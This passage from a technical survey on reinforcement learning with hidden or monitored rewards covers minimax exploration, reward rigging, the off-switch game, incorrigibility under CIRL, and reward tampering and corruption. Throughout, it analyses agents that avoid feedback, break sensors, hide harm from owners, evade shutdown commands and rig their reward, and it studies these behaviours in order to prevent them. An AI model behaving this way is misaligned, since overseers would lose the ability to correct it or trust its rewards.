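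The bound shows how the difficulty grows, but it is not a useful estimate of how many steps a real program needs. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, dividing by (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies the bound by ten billion.

The main test was a grid called Bottleneck. Taking the treasure chest gives a reward of 1, taking the gold bars gives 0.1 and meeting the snake gives −10. Several other cells also give −10, but the monitor never shows this. A button turns monitoring on or off, and each step with monitoring on subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The minimax-optimal policy avoids the snake and the cells with hidden penalties, turns the monitor off if it was on at the start, and goes to the treasure.

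Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy on average over 30 runs, though much more slowly when the monitor revealed only 5% of rewards while on. Directed exploration kept walking into the hidden cells because its reward model kept its random initial values for them. Starting the model with low values would correct this in the long run. Monitored MBIE-EB needed about 30% fewer steps when it was given a description of how the 5% monitor worked.

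The researchers also compared the two methods on 48 combinations of grid and monitor from the earlier work. Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. Some of this advantage is unrelated to hidden rewards, since Monitored MBIE-EB also learned much faster on River Swim, a standard test with a strong current, when every reward was visible. They tuned Monitored MBIE-EB's constants by hand for each environment.

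### What pessimism gives up

In Bottleneck, the hidden cells had the lowest possible reward, so the worst-case assumption was correct. If their reward had been high, the agent would still have avoided them, and its policy would still have been the best under the minimax criterion.

In the choice between gold, snake and treasure, suppose that left leads to the treasure with probability p and to the snake otherwise. With Bottleneck's rewards, going left is worth p − 10(1 − p) on average, compared with 0.1 for the gold. An agent that maximises its expected reward goes left if p is above about 0.92. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold even if p is 0.99, and gets 0.79 less on average than it would by going left. It doesn't use probabilities for hidden rewards at all, unlike a Bayesian agent that never chooses to observe its rewards and has to act on its prior.

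Its behaviour also depends on the lowest possible reward, which the designer has to specify. Suppose the only way to the treasure passes through a cell whose reward is hidden. If the lowest possible reward is −10, the agent avoids the cell and takes the gold instead. If it is −0.1, the agent crosses the cell because it comes out ahead even in the worst case. A designer who sets this number very low to be safe may get an agent that rarely goes where it can't see its rewards.

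An agent with this kind of pessimism also doesn't use what it has learned elsewhere. If watering 50 plants in monitored rooms has earned a reward every time, that should be evidence about a plant in the next room. An agent that learns a separate table entry for each state can't generalize in this way.

### Guessing hidden rewards from similar states

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table with neural networks. Its agent waters plants on a 10×10 grid. The agent earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. With eight plants in random positions, there are more than 10²¹ possible states, too many for a table. One network learns to predict the environment's reward from the examples the agent has seen, and a second learns the expected return using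 the first network's predictions.

The first test was essentially an ARL problem, in which the agent could see its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. Over ten runs, the agent came close to the best possible return and soon stopped choosing to see its reward. The test shows that a network can replace the table, but because the agent explored by taking random actions, as in ε-greedy, it doesn't show that the network solves the problem of deciding when to observe the reward.

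In the next test, the agent saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable because the agent's observations can't rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. A strictly minimax-optimal agent would have no reason to water them. But the network had learned from the left half that watering dry plants is good, and the agent watered on both sides and earned similar amounts from each.

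Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured how well the network predicted rewards it had never seen by dividing its average squared error on these hidden rewards by its error on visible ones. The ratio in this test was 1.004, so the network was practically as accurate on hidden rewards as on visible ones.

In the next test, the unmonitored half also contained four cacti. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the agent never sees that penalty. Cacti look different from other plants in the agent's input, yet it watered them about as often as the plants around them. The error ratio rose above two billion, mostly because the error on visible rewards was close to zero. Predicting +1 when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. The network's accuracy on visible rewards gave no indication that it was wrong about cacti.

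Both results occur because the agent treats similar things alike. This helps if the hidden rewards follow the same pattern as the visible ones, but the agent can't test whether they do.

### A more selective kind of caution

To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks on the same visible rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions should be similar for familiar plants and may differ for unfamiliar ones. The policy is then trained with a method called k-of-N. Each round draws N of the networks at random, picks the k that predict the lowest return for the policy, and updates the policy to raise its average return under those k. When k equals N, the policy is optimized for the average of all the drawn networks, and when k is small, it is optimized for only the most pessimistic ones.

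This is milder than minimax-optimality, which assumes the lowest possible value for every hidden reward, because the agent is pessimistic only to the extent that its networks disagree.

For this test, cacti also grew in the monitored half, so the agent could learn to leave them alone. The unmonitored half had some new plants that the agent had never seen with a reward. The agent's input describes each type of plant by three digits. Ordinary plants are 1-1-0 and cacti are 0-1-1, and the new plants used the remaining combinations. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs for an agent with a single reward network, and how that number changed under two cautious policies:

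| Type of plant | Single network | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, 1-0-0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New, 1-1-1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New, 0-1-0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |
| New, 0-0-1 and 1-0-1 | 0 | No change | No change |

The single network led the agent to water the 1-0-0 plant about as often as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling think this is because the plant's description is the exact opposite of a cactus's, which made it look like a "super-plant". The number of waterings varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Both cautious policies cut waterings of the 1-0-0 plant by about four fifths and watered ordinary plants more often, including those in the unmonitored half. A strict minimax policy would not have watered those unmonitored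 plants either.

Some of the improvement may have come from using many networks instead of one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling point out that a well-trained group of networks is often more accurate than a single network, which would explain why the cautious agents did more of the ordinary watering. Going from 5-of-10 to the much more cautious 1-of-10 made little further difference to how often the agent watered the 1-0-0 plant, which was still about 0.8 times per episode.

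The method also depends on the networks disagreeing. They all learn from the same visible rewards, so they can all make the same mistake about a hidden one. If all 500 had predicted a reward for watering some harmful plant, using the lowest prediction would have helped no more than using the average, and the agent would have watered the plant.

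## Reasons an agent would avoid reward feedback

The agent that watered the cacti never saw its penalty, but it was not trying to avoid seeing it. Other agents deliberately avoid feedback because they expect to do better without it. Some only want to save the fee, while others would break a sensor to keep a bad score from showing.

Good's theorem helps to tell these agents apart. An agent that meets its five premises never expects to lose by looking at a reward, so an agent that does expect to lose must break one of them. Premise 5 has two halves, which lead to quite different behaviour when they fail:

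| Premise that fails | What the agent avoids | Would a free look end the avoidance? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, first half: looking is free | Looks worth less than their price | Yes |
| 3: utility doesn't depend on what the agent has seen | The sight of low rewards | No |
| 4: the agent will choose by its present aims | Answers that would change its aims | No |
| 5, second half: looking changes nothing else | Feedback that leads to correction or shutdown | No |

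(Optimism and Thompson sampling avoid feedback too, but only because they plan as if no observation could change their beliefs, which breaks premise 2.)

Based on the last column, one check is to set the query cost c to zero. If the agent still takes extra steps to avoid seeing its rewards, it wasn't avoiding them because of the query cost.

### Declining a look because of its price

In example A, with ten rounds left, querying the unknown arm gains the agent 1.7 − c, where c is the fee. At a fee of 2, querying would lose the agent 0.3, so it is right to decline. At a fee of 1, it queries. The designers also subtract the fee when they score the agent, so its refusal isn't a problem for them.

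Avoiding queries to save c is harmless only if c matches the designers' actual cost. If a query costs them 0.5 but they set c to 2, the agent turns down a query that would have gained them 1.2, because c is wrong and not because of the agent's motives.

A monitor can also give an agent a bonus for not observing its reward. Parisi and colleagues built a grid with five monitors, one of which, chosen at random, is on at each step. Querying the monitor that is on reveals the reward but carries a penalty of 0.2, while querying any other reveals nothing and gives a bonus of 0.001. The best policy is to walk to the goal while querying monitors that are off, since an agent that already knows the way doesn't need to see the reward.

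Until an agent has seen the reward of 1 at the goal, all its experience favours asking the wrong monitor. An agent that explored at random and learned from averages of the rewards it had seen needed 2,146 steps on average to find the best policy. An otherwise identical agent that always saw its rewards needed 1,568, so most of the difficulty came from having so many actions to try. The gap was larger when the rewards were noisy and the agent had to see each one many times. The first agent then needed about 56,000 steps, and the one that always saw its rewards needed about 23,000.

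### A test with a known reward

Premise 3 fails for an agent that maximises its seen return, which leaves out every reward it doesn't observe. We can identify such an agent by giving it a single action whose reward r it already knows. It can't learn anything from a query, so it has no good reason to pay for one.

For an agent that maximises true return, a step is worth r without a query and r − c with one. It never queries, whatever r is. For an agent that maximises seen return, a step is worth 0 without a query and r − c with one. It queries at every step if r is greater than c and never if r is smaller. Over 100 steps with c = 0.2, the results are:

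| Agent | Known reward | Queries | True return | Seen return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises true return | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximises seen return | 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Maximises true return | −1 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Maximises seen return | −1 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

When the reward is 1, the second agent wastes 20 on observing a reward it already knows. When the reward is −1, it prefers to act unobserved, but the agent with the right goal does too, to save the fee, so the one-action test can't distinguish them.

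Suppose the agent could also take a second action with a known reward of 0.1. An agent that maximises true return takes that action at every step and earns 10. The other agent assigns a value of 0 to either action if it doesn't look at the reward, and −0.1 to taking the better action and looking. It therefore has no reason to prefer the harmless action, and would choose the harmful one if it were even slightly more convenient.

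This kind of hiding can occur even when monitoring is free. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places in a row, A, B and C. The rewards for moving between A and B are −10 in one direction and +2 in the other. Between B and C, they are −1 and +1. The best policy is to alternate between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. An agent that treats unseen rewards as zero instead alternates between A and B, and monitors only the move that earns +2. It counts a gain of 2 per round trip when it is losing 8.

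### The robot and the spilled water

The household robot in the same paper gets its rewards from its owner and from smart sensors, which don't cover the whole house and sometimes fail. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, it gets no negative reward. Parisi and colleagues argue that it shouldn't conclude that spilling water is fine, or that it can escape negative feedback by avoiding the owner or damaging the sensors.

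Penalizing the robot later, when the owner comes home to a wet floor, may not solve this. The water may dry first, or the penalty may teach the robot to spill water only where the owner won't notice.

In a Mon-MDP, the reward for spilling water doesn't depend on the monitor, so a robot that has spilled water once in front of its owner knows that the same penalty applies when no one is home. Breaking a sensor changes the feedback the robot sees later but doesn't change the penalty.

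### What to put in place of a blank

The learning program still has to do something when it receives ⊥. Suppose it replaces every ⊥ with some constant k. Considering one step at a time, the agent expects r − c if it asks for monitoring and k if it doesn't, so it asks when

r > k + c.

With k = 0, this is the rule for an agent that maximises seen return. A programmer who replaces missing rewards with zeros therefore changes the agent's goal, even though zero looks like a neutral choice.

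Parisi and colleagues tested several constants on 3×3 grids. On one of them, the goal gives a reward of 1, stepping on a penalty cell gives −10, and asking for monitoring costs 0.2:

| Value in place of ⊥ | Asks if the reward is above | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9.8 | Ask for monitoring all the time |
| 0 | 0.2 | Ask only on reaching the goal, and walk over penalty cells unmonitored |
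| 1 | 1.2 | Never ask, and never go to the goal |
| Average of the rewards seen for that action | Never | Take a safe route to the goal without asking |

The agent in the third row avoids the goal because reaching it would end the episode and stop the imaginary rewards of 1. In the last row, k equals r once the agent has seen enough rewards. The condition then becomes r > r + c, which is never true, so this agent neither avoids reward feedback nor requests it unnecessarily.

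Skipping the update whenever the reward is hidden (⊥) doesn't work either, because the estimates for unmonitored actions never change from their starting values. The agent asked for monitoring at every step when the starting value was low, but never asked and wandered at random when it was 1. On a grid where a button switched monitoring on and off, the agent could find the goal only while monitoring was on.

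Two other methods kept separate estimates for the environment's rewards and the monitor's fees. Both avoided the penalty cells whether or not they were monitored, so separating the estimates was enough to stop the hiding. But they failed on the button grid because they combined the two estimates badly. One chose its move in the environment first and never made the detour to switch off the monitor. The other added the estimates together. In one corner, one estimate favoured going down and the other favoured going right, but their sum favoured neither, so the agent got stuck there, bumping into the wall.

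Pessimism also removes the gain from avoiding feedback. But the crudely pessimistic agent in the table's first row treats every blank as a very low reward, so it gives up 0.2 reward a step to avoid blanks, even where it already knows the reward. Monitored MBIE-EB doesn't have this loss because it is pessimistic only about rewards it has never seen, though it still avoids places where the monitor never works.

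If the agent can see each reward at least occasionally, the better remedy is to have it learn each reward's average and count that average whenever the reward is unseen. This works only if the agent has seen the penalty for the harmful action or for a similar enough one. An agent that has never seen a penalty for watering a cactus, or for anything like it, can't estimate that penalty and so can't take it into account.

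### Answers that change the agent's aims

Premise 4 requires the agent to make its later choices according to its present aims. Suppose an agent wants money and knows that asking a certain question will make it want something else. Asking would then be a loss by its present aims, even if the answer is true and costs nothing.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that is still learning its reward function while it acts. It tries to score as highly as possible on whichever reward function it ends up with. The value of a policy π is

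V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σᵣ P(R | h) · R(h),

where the second sum runs over the possible reward functions R. A history h is everything the agent does and observes, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process gives to R after that history. The history appears twice after P(h | π). The agent can raise V by doing well on a reward function, or by bringing about a history that leaves it with an easier one.

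In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. In a small grid version of this example, money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and the agent loses 0.1 each turn. Until the agent has asked a parent, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half.

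Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows it. If it goes straight to the money, it expects half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn, or 4.9. If it asks its father and then fetches the stethoscope, it gets 1, minus 0.3 for the turns, or 0.7. So it takes the money without asking. Its return is −0.1 when scored by the answer it knew it would get. Removing the penalty for turns wouldn't change its choice, because it would then be comparing 5 with 1.

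(One could equally put this refusal under premise 3, since the money is worth 5 to an agent that hasn't asked and nothing to one that has.)

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to learn on average. In the example, the agent should expect the doctor's reward function if it asks and an even mixture of the two reward functions if it doesn't.

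A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function, and the agent can only discover them:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every possible environment μ.

The agent's actions then affect how much it knows about its reward function without changing the function itself. Active reinforcement learning meets this condition by definition, because the environment produces the same reward whether or not the agent queries it.

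Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin flip and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions. Each is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the program is rewarded if the other side wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

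They trained agents on the career grid with four different sets of expectations. They took the mother's answer to be the correct one, and compared the standard agent with one whose reward function is "whatever the mother would say if asked":

| What the agent expects | Learning process | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Return by the mother's answer | Return of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
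| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | Unriggable, but influenceable | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both give the same answer, but it could be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

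In the first row, the standard agent accepts a penalty of 0.4 to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker's reward function takes effect only once the agent hears that answer. The same defect makes the agent refuse to ask in the second row. In the third row, the agent asks its father only because he is closer, and he gives the wrong answer half the time.

The other agent uses what Armstrong and colleagues call counterfactual learning. In their example, someone will write a reward in an envelope in an hour. An agent told to maximise that reward can write a large reward there itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because that doesn't change what would have been there.

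This agent still asks questions when the answers improve its expected return enough to justify the detour. In the third row, going straight to the money gives an expected return of 4.9. Asking the mother first lets the agent pick up the stethoscope in the half of cases where that is right. This adds 0.5, but the detour takes four more turns, which subtracts 0.4, leaving a net gain of 0.1. If the mother stood one square further away, the agent would stop asking, which would be reasonable because the answer would no longer justify the longer detour.

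The remedy requires the designers to settle nearly everything before the learning process starts. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a program to apply them to the world, and choose a counterfactual that gives the right answer. If the father had been the better judge, the agent in the third row would still have made the longer trip to the mother and got worse advice.

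### When the supervisor can switch the agent off

Feedback from people usually changes other things too. A supervisor who sees a bad result may correct the agent or switch it off, and an agent that expects this may prefer that the supervisor not see the result. In that case, the second half of premise 5 does not hold.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the situation to one decision. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but only she knows U. The robot can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

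Suppose U is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.7. The robot therefore gains 0.3 by leaving its switch alone. In general, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting beats the best alternative by

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}.

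This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the result is exactly analogous to the fact that information never has negative value. Being switched off removes an option, but the human switches the robot off only when it would have given up that option itself if it knew what she knows.

That argument depends on her getting it right. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, and the robot gives the action a probability p, above one half, of being worth 1 and otherwise expects −1. Waiting is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e, and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. Waiting is better only when

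e < 1 − p.

So the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. It accepts a human error rate of up to 30% at p = 0.7 but no more than 1% at p = 0.99, and if it is sure of U, it defers only to a human who never makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out a more realistic version in which the human errs more often when less is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

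Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and a correction is any case where she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The first term is what it gains because her choice depends on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. When a toddler is riding alone in a self-driving car, the first term is tiny, and the car is right not to let the child switch it off.

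Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot very uncertain makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot did the most good when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

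The robot therefore loses its willingness to be corrected as it learns, just as a bandit agent stops querying once it knows enough. This does little harm when its confidence is justified, but is dangerous if the robot is wrong.

### Robots with a mistake in their goals

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes that robot. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot infers from a human's behaviour what she wants. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky action has and tells the robot what to do. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the −50 as 54.

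The faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no instruction can change its choice, and the human's knowledge has no value to it. The robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 per game across all games. The other 95% could add at most 1.9 to the human's average earnings per game.

Carey then gives the human a shutdown command she can use after the robot's first move. It doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more from carrying on than from stopping, and so it carries on. He goes through several repairs:

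| Change to the robot | What the faulty robot does | Best result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ignores the shutdown command | Below 0 |
| Always obeys the shutdown command | Stops when told to | 0.9 |
| The same, but it can avoid the place where the command works | Avoids that place | Below 0 |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Stops, but so does a robot with no fault | 0 |
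| It gets whatever it would have expected from carrying on | Stops if avoiding the command costs a little, and avoids it if that gains a little | 0.9 or below 0 |

The third row is the plainest example of avoiding feedback. The robot can't disobey the command, so it stays away from where it would receive one. The last row is a method called utility indifference. Carey thinks it is too fragile to rely on, because the robot might find some slight use for the shutdown button's parts, which would be enough to end its indifference.

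*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups indifference with two other approaches, uncertainty (as in the off-switch game) and ignorance. An ignorant agent plans as if nobody will ever shut it down or change its software. Q-learning comes close to this because it values each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid a shutdown button, but also no reason to keep the button working.

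Carey chose the sign error as an extreme case to prove a point, and it doesn't show how often real systems would fail this way. His broader argument is more persuasive. People need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed, but the result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the robot's beliefs about what the human wants are correct. They left errors in the robot's model to future work. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small piece of verified code. Uncertainty gives a well-built agent a good reason to accept feedback, but people still need an off switch that works when the agent is badly built.

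Later work sets out more exactly what such a guarantee requires. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent's shutdown behaviour is sound under four conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt have also proposed a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises. Under this standard, the agent must obey the shutdown command and also make sure that the human gives it whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. A household robot that always stops when told to, but removes evidence of the harm it has done before its owner gets home, would fail this standard.

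### Taking away the gain from hiding

Another approach leaves the agent's plans alone and changes only what it gains by concealing them. The designers give the agent a free way to override its monitor, so that every action a comes in two versions, one that overrides the monitor and one that accepts it. They then replace the agent's reward with

Q\*(s, a with the override) + δ if the agent accepts monitoring,

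and the same without δ if it doesn't. Q\* is the best return the agent could get under its original goal, and δ is a small bonus. The discount factor is zero, so the agent cares only about the reward for its present action.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 to it if nobody interferes, and 4 if a sensor reports the plan and the owner stops it. Breaking the sensor first reduces the robot's total by 1. Under its original goal, the robot breaks the sensor, because 9 is more than 4. Under the new goal, it gets 10 + δ for starting the plan with the sensor on and at most 9 + δ for breaking the sensor first, because breaking it no longer helps. The robot therefore leaves the sensor alone, and the owner stops the plan.

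The robot's plan is as bad as before, so a good outcome depends on the owner noticing and acting. The agent has no reason to fool the monitor, but also no reason to help the monitor understand what it sees. The designers also need good estimates of each action's value when the monitor is overridden, which requires letting the agent override it some of the time during training.

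## Reasons an agent would seek or alter reward feedback

A robot that breaks a sensor gets less feedback than it could. Other agents take extra steps to get more, and they can have two quite different reasons.

Suppose the company that makes one of the treatments in the medical trial pays for another evaluation. If it wants to find out whether the treatment works, it can use any competent doctor, and an unfavourable report is as useful as a favourable one. If it wants a favourable report to show a regulator, it looks for a lenient doctor and has no use for an unfavourable report. The company orders an evaluation in both cases, but it gains from a false report only in the second.

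### Information and control

A causal influence diagram can show which of these reasons an agent could have. Its nodes stand for the agent's decision, the quantities the agent maximises and the other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define two incentives. One is the value of information, which the unknown arm's payout has in example A. The other is an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if the effect of its decision on X, taken by itself, changes the total it can expect.

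Everitt and colleagues illustrate a control incentive with a program that picks posts for a user and earns a point for each click. If the user saw the posts the program would normally pick, but held the opinions that some other posts would have produced, the number of clicks might change. If it would, the program can gain by influencing the user's opinions. An agent can have a control incentive over a variable only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to that variable and on to something the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues remove the path by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the program no longer earns anything from the change.

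The test for value of information is different. The agent can't gain from seeing X if X tells it nothing new about the rewards its decision can still affect. The rewards along the path of Late Fork, for example, fail this test.

Both tests use only the diagram's arrows, so they can rule out an incentive without any numbers but can't show how strong an incentive is. They also depend on the arrows being correct.

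### Active reinforcement learning as a diagram

Take the first two rounds of example A, and suppose the agent can query only in the first. The diagram has these arrows:

- The unknown arm's fixed payout affects the rewards in both rounds and the report the agent sees after the first.
- The first choice (which arm to pull, and whether to query) affects the first reward, the fee and the report.
- The report goes into the second choice.
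- The second choice affects the second reward.

The agent maximises the sum of the two rewards minus the fee. The report, which is either a number or ⊥, is not part of that total. The agent's first choice can affect the report, but the report can affect the total only by influencing the agent's second choice.

According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), if an observation can affect an agent's total reward only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else. An agent that maximises true return can therefore have a reason to query its reward, but no reason to raise the number it sees.

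When an agent maximises the return it sees, the diagram has one more arrow, directly from the reported reward to that return. The agent can therefore gain from a higher reported reward without using it to make any decision.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes a similar distinction using the example of a step count. The agent gains nothing by setting the count to a fixed number, but it can gain from controlling how the count is produced, because the count could then give it better information.

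An agent that only wants information can still cause harm. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. ARL rules this out because each query costs c and only reveals a number. A real agent might have many ways of asking, and each would need a cost that covered the harm to the person asked.

### Three evaluators

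So far the monitor has been truthful. Suppose instead that the agent can choose among three evaluators in each round of example A. The strict evaluator charges 0.3 and reports the true reward. The other two are free. The generous evaluator adds 1 to every score, and the constant evaluator always shows 1.

The table gives the best result each agent can expect over ten rounds if only one evaluator is available. Seen return is the sum of the displayed numbers, whether or not they are true.

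| Evaluator | Expected true return of an agent that maximises it | Expected seen return of an agent that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 |
| Strict | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Generous | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Constant | 5.0 | 10.0 |

An agent that maximises true return and knows the biases uses the generous evaluator once, on the unknown arm. If the evaluator shows 2, the arm's true reward is 1, and if it shows 1, the true reward is 0. The agent ignores the constant evaluator, which would show 1 in both cases.

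The agent that maximises seen return also picks the generous evaluator, but uses it in all ten rounds. Making the strict evaluator free would distinguish the two agents. The agent that maximises seen return would still pay up to 1 per round for the generous evaluator, while the other agent would have no preference between the two evaluators.

In this problem the second agent's preference does no harm, since adding 1 to every score leaves the better arm ahead. But suppose the only actions left have true rewards of −0.2 and −1. The generous evaluator would show 0.8 and 0, while the constant evaluator would show 1 for both. The agent would switch to the constant evaluator and no longer have a reason to choose the less harmful action.

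The first agent does well only because it knows the biases. If it treated the generous evaluator's number as the true reward, it would see a 1 from a worthless arm and keep choosing that arm to the end. Its expected true return would be 4.0, less than the 5.0 it gets without looking. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent updates its beliefs on a false assumption about how the number was produced. The agent could discover the bias by trying the evaluator on the safe arm, where a display of 1.5 would reveal the inflation because the true reward is known to be 0.5. The constant evaluator would show 1 there, which might also mean an added 0.5, so the agent would need a second known reward to tell which bias the evaluator has.

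### Changing the rule that produces the score

An agent might also change the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways to tamper with rewards. The agent can alter the program that computes the reward, or it can give that program false input. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent that should collect diamonds can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera, and the program counts them as diamonds.

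Another of their grids contains rocks, diamonds, a user and two switches that set the reward for each kind of object to +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds. At the start the switches are set wrongly, so that the agent earns rewards for rocks, but passing the user corrects them. What happens depends on exactly what the agent maximises:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will observe | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
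| Reward by the present settings, allowing for how new settings would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Reward by the present settings, ignoring how new settings would change its later behaviour | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| The reward the user intends, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user at once, and then collects diamonds |

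The agent that protects its current settings avoids correction even though it isn't seeking a higher number. Only the agent in the last row seeks feedback to learn from it. This agent needs an accurate account of how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this relation from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it.

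### When any report could be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn if nobody tells it which of its reward readings are wrong. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the number the agent sees. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

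If every kind of reward corruption is possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. Every world has a mirror image where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent sees the same numbers. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image, so it can't do well in both.

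Let M be the most that any agent could earn in the original world and m the least. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible agent, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. The robot has as much reason to suspect the reading it gets for baking a cake as the high reading it gets in the shower, and nothing it observes can show which is false.

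An agent can do badly even when few states give false readings. Everitt and colleagues show that the worst-case regret can still be 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 with ten states, when the agent can move freely, most states have fairly high rewards, and at most two of n risky states give false readings. This holds even for an agent that wants only the true reward and treats each reading as evidence of it. Once the agent has visited every state, it settles in the one that looks best on that evidence. In the worst case, that state has very little true reward, and the state with a true reward of 1 gives the lowest reading. Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't show how often an agent would do this badly.

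### A second opinion from somewhere else

Part of the problem is that the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a fault raises the reading there, it affects every reading of that reward. Active reinforcement learning (ARL) has the same weakness, since the agent can query the reward only for the action it is taking.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the sensor is faulty in at most one of them. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

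Now suppose the agent can learn both states' rewards from either state, and the sensor reads "0 and 1" in each. These readings could be wrong only if the sensor were faulty in both states, so the agent can be certain that the rewards are 0 and 1.

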